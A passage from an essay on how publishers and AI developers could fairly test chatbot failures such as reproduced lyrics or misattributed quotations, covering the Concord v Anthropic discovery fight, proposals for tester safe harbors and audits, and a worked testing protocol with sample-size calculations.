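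In October 2025 van Keulen ordered the publishers to count their own prompts in the sample and to state how many had and had not produced lyrics. The publishers planned to argue that Claude's safeguards had failed in their tests, so fairness required that Anthropic be able to show how often the safeguards had worked. The parties soon disagreed about a second set of some 15,000 pairs, which Anthropic had found with keyword searches. In the *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), Anthropic asked for the same counts for this set. The publishers replied that they would not rely on their own prompts in it, and that the counts could mislead because the set wasn't random. The publishers were right that the set can't give a rate for all users, but Anthropic had good reason to want to know how many of the pairs came from its opponents.

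ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) reported that by December, van Keulen had ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt and output from the tests that their investigators and witnesses ran after the lawsuit began, including the failures and the prompts that lawyers had drafted. They also had to disclose the total number of prompts in their investigations before and after the suit. The order is much closer to *Mayne* than her refusal seven months earlier was.

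Reaching that point had taken more than two years of litigation. Anthropic still argues that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The two sides argued the case before Judge Eumi Lee on 21 October 2026, and she had not ruled three days later, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that Lee complained at one hearing that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. The parties could have agreed on those categories before anyone ran a test.

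Outside a lawsuit, a developer can suspend testers' accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group also proposed standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at each developer, and a centre that would pass reports to other affected companies. These proposals would protect testers but wouldn't give them logs or old snapshots. The promise also might not protect a newspaper preparing a lawsuit, because a developer could easily argue that the newspaper's motive wasn't research.

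*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, calls for much deeper access, with independent auditors using non-public information to check leading developers' safety and security claims. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Such audits would focus more on dangerous failures than on copied or misquoted articles, but an auditor who already had secure access could also keep old versions of a system for use in later disputes.

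| Arrangement | Access | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| English patent experiments | The method, the work-up and a repetition | The party that runs the experiment, at least at first | Either side can present the results in court |
| Expert under Rule 706 | Whatever the judge orders | The parties, in shares the judge sets | The expert reports to the parties and can testify |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange | Each other's models through an API, with fewer safeguards | Each company used its own staff | Each published its own findings |
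| The Concord sample | 5 million pairs from user conversations | Anthropic had to produce them | The parties may use them in the case but can't freely publish them |
| Protection for good-faith testers | Mostly the same as any customer's | The testers, unless a developer offers free access | The testers, usually after warning the developer |
| Independent frontier audits | Non-public records and systems | Open to negotiation, and risky if the developer alone chooses and pays | The auditor, without the developer's secrets |

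None of these arrangements gives an outsider a preserved product, a fair set of prompts and the freedom to publish an unwelcome result.

### A protocol for one dispute

Suppose the Saltmarsh Gazette complains that a chatbot invents claims and credits them to the newspaper. The Gazette believes this happens in about 1 percent of answers to questions about its stories, while the developer puts it at about 0.1 percent. They could settle the matter as follows.

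1. The two sides write down the claim. They define a failure as an answer that credits the Gazette with a factual statement it never published, and they agree which product and which dates the claim covers. Each also records what result would change its mind. They deposit this plan with a third party before anyone runs the test, a step called pre-registration. Neither can then accuse the other of changing the question after seeing the answer.

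2. The developer searches its logs for questions about stories the Gazette covered, using search terms that both sides have approved, and removes personal details. It also removes prompts from either side's known test accounts. A neutral operator draws the test prompts from this pool at random. This answers the developer's usual objection that the accuser asked questions nobody else would ask. Each side may add up to 1,000 prompts of its own, but the operator reports those results separately.

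3. The operator receives a snapshot of the whole product as it was on the agreed date, including the model's weights, hidden instructions, filters and a copy of the web pages it could retrieve. The developer therefore can't answer a bad result by saying that it has since changed the system, and the Gazette can't blame the current version for an old fault. A published hash lets both sides check that nobody has altered the snapshot.

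4. An operator with no recent income from either side runs the test. A university laboratory or a public testing institute could do it. The Gazette and the developer each pay half in advance, so the operator has no reason to please whoever might pay the bill. Neither side has to trust the other's staff.

5. The operator logs every attempt, including errors, refusals and trial runs, and gives both sides the complete log at the end. This deals with the suspicion that someone has left out negative results, which has followed Exhibit J since 2024.

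6. Two graders check each answer against the Gazette's full archive without knowing who supplied the prompt. The operator mixes in several hundred answers that careful journalists have written in the chatbot's style. If the graders find failures in those too, the operator can estimate how many of the chatbot's apparent failures are false alarms. The broadcasters' study had no such comparison, so a developer could reasonably ask how often its graders would have failed a human.

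7. Either side can demand one repetition with a fresh draw of prompts, and can send an expert to watch. The operator publishes both results and combines them, so a party that dislikes the first can't replace it with the second. This meets the objection that the first result was a fluke or that the operator made a mistake.

8. The operator publishes the count, its margin of error and the plan within 30 days, whatever the result. Neither side can veto publication, so readers needn't wonder how many other tests ended in silence. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman gave their arbiter a similar power.

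The protocol requires the developer to give the operator access to its product and logs. It also requires the Gazette to open its archive and accept that the public may learn its complaint was exaggerated.

### How many prompts the test needs

If p is the expected failure rate and d is the margin of error, the number of prompts needed for 95 percent confidence is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d².

For a failure rate of 1 percent and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500 prompts, of which about 95 should produce failures. The table keeps the margin at a fifth of the rate.

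| Failure rate | Margin of error | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 points | 860 |
| 1 percent | 0.2 points | 9,500 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.02 points | 96,000 |
| 1.2 per million | 0.24 per million | 80 million |

The last row uses OpenAI's rate for copied news articles. No operator could grade 80 million answers by hand, so settling a dispute about a failure that rare requires an automatic search of real logs. A prompt test is more useful for faults such as misquotation, which seem to be more common and a program can't easily detect.

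If the Gazette and the developer only want to know whose figure is closer to the truth, 1,000 prompts could be enough, rather than 9,500. At the Gazette's rate of 1 percent, the operator would expect ten failures, and at the developer's 0.1 percent, one. They could agree that five or more failures support the Gazette and four or fewer support the developer. By the Poisson formula, this rule would wrongly favour the developer 3 percent of the time if the true rate were 1 percent, and wrongly favour the Gazette 0.4 percent of the time if it were 0.1 percent. If the true rate were 0.5 percent, though, each side would have a roughly even chance of winning. The 9,500-prompt test is better if they want a figure for damages or a licence fee.

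The formula assumes 9,500 separate questions. An operator could save effort by asking 950 questions ten times each, but a chatbot that invents a quotation once is likely to do it again when asked the same question. If the correlation between repeated answers is 0.3, the 9,500 answers contain only as much information as about 2,600 independent ones (9,500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the margin of error nearly doubles, to 0.38 points.

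Grading errors can distort the result more than a small sample does. If graders wrongly fail one good answer in 200, they will add about 47 false failures to the 95 real ones, and the measured failure rate will be 1.5 percent. More prompts wouldn't correct this, because the false failures would increase in proportion. The journalists' answers in step 6 would reveal frequent errors of this kind, but several hundred answers would measure the error rate only roughly.

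Two tests of an unchanged product will rarely give exactly the same rate. With 9,500 prompts in each test, the rates can easily differ by 0.28 percentage points by chance. The parties should agree before the first test on how large a difference chance could explain. Otherwise, whichever side prefers the second result will call the difference a contradiction.

The grading would be affordable. Two graders spending two minutes each on 9,500 answers would take 633 hours in total, which would cost $38,000 at $60 an hour. That is about 1 percent of what The New York Times spent on its generative-AI litigation in one quarter. Running a large model securely and preparing the logs could cost far more, but the parties already pay rival experts to duplicate much of this work.

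### Secrets, patches and reluctance

Developers have good reason to worry about handing over a snapshot, because the weights of a leading model are extremely valuable and would be easier to steal from a university laboratory than from a data centre. The developer could instead run the snapshot on its own machines while the operator and the Gazette's expert watched, as in an English patent case. But observers learn much less from watching a server than from watching a chemical reaction, so the operator would need attestation or another technical check that the agreed version produced the answers.

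User data is easier to protect, because the published result is only a count. The operator can work with coded names, as in the Concord case, and show the Gazette only the conversations that contain a failure. The conversations also need some redaction, because people often reveal who they are in their questions. But too much redaction would spoil the evidence. OpenAI's 19 billion redactions made its first set of logs almost useless, and a grader can't judge a misquotation if a program has deleted the name of the newspaper.

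Accusers, by contrast, fear that notice will let the developer fix the fault before anyone tests for it. Getty dropped its claim about copied photographs in Stable Diffusion's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025). To guard against this, the Gazette could keep its prompts sealed until the test begins, and the operator could use a snapshot taken before the Gazette gave notice.

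Those precautions only partly help. The Gazette can't copy a closed model, so an early snapshot exists only if the developer makes one routinely, before it knows of any complaint. Many developers probably keep old weights, but they may not keep the filters, hidden instructions and web pages that were used with them. If the developer holds the only copy, the Gazette also has to trust the developer to hand over the right one.

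Sealing the prompts only partly hides the test from the developer. The Gazette must have run some tests before it complained, and the developer can look for those in its logs, as OpenAI did for the Exhibit J examples. The notice also has to describe the claim. Even without seeing the prompts, a developer that learns it will be tested for misattributed quotations can instruct its chatbot to stop naming newspapers as sources. And if the operator has to use the developer's servers, the developer can read the prompts as they arrive.

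The snapshot would still show how the old version behaved, which is the evidence required for a claim of past harm. But it can't show how the repaired version behaves, and a claim about the current product would fail, perhaps rightly. Users are better off if a developer fixes a defect on the day it receives notice. US courts already encourage this by generally refusing to treat a later repair as proof of earlier fault, and the protocol should do the same.

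A shared preference for not knowing the failure rate may be harder to overcome. Suppose the developer would pay the Gazette $10 million for a licence if the rate were 1 percent and $1 million if it were 0.1 percent. If both privately think the two rates equally likely, they can settle for $5.5 million. A test would cost them money and expose each to a bad result, with no gain on average, even though the public would learn something useful.

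If the two sides sincerely disagree, both should want the test. If the Gazette is 80 percent sure of the higher rate, it expects to receive $8.2 million after a test. If the developer is 80 percent sure of the lower rate, it expects to pay $2.8 million. Each would therefore prefer the test to settling at the midpoint. A party that sounds very confident in public but refuses a fair test may be less confident in private, though it could also be worried about leaks or cost.

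A court may therefore have to insist on such a procedure. An English patent court can, because a party needs its permission to rely on a contested experiment. A US judge could use Rule 706 to appoint someone to run the test early in a case, while the old version of the system still exists. Without a lawsuit, the best time for a publisher and a developer to agree on a procedure is when they sign a licence. Neither knows yet which of them a future test will favour, so they have less reason to argue over what counts as a failure or who runs the test.
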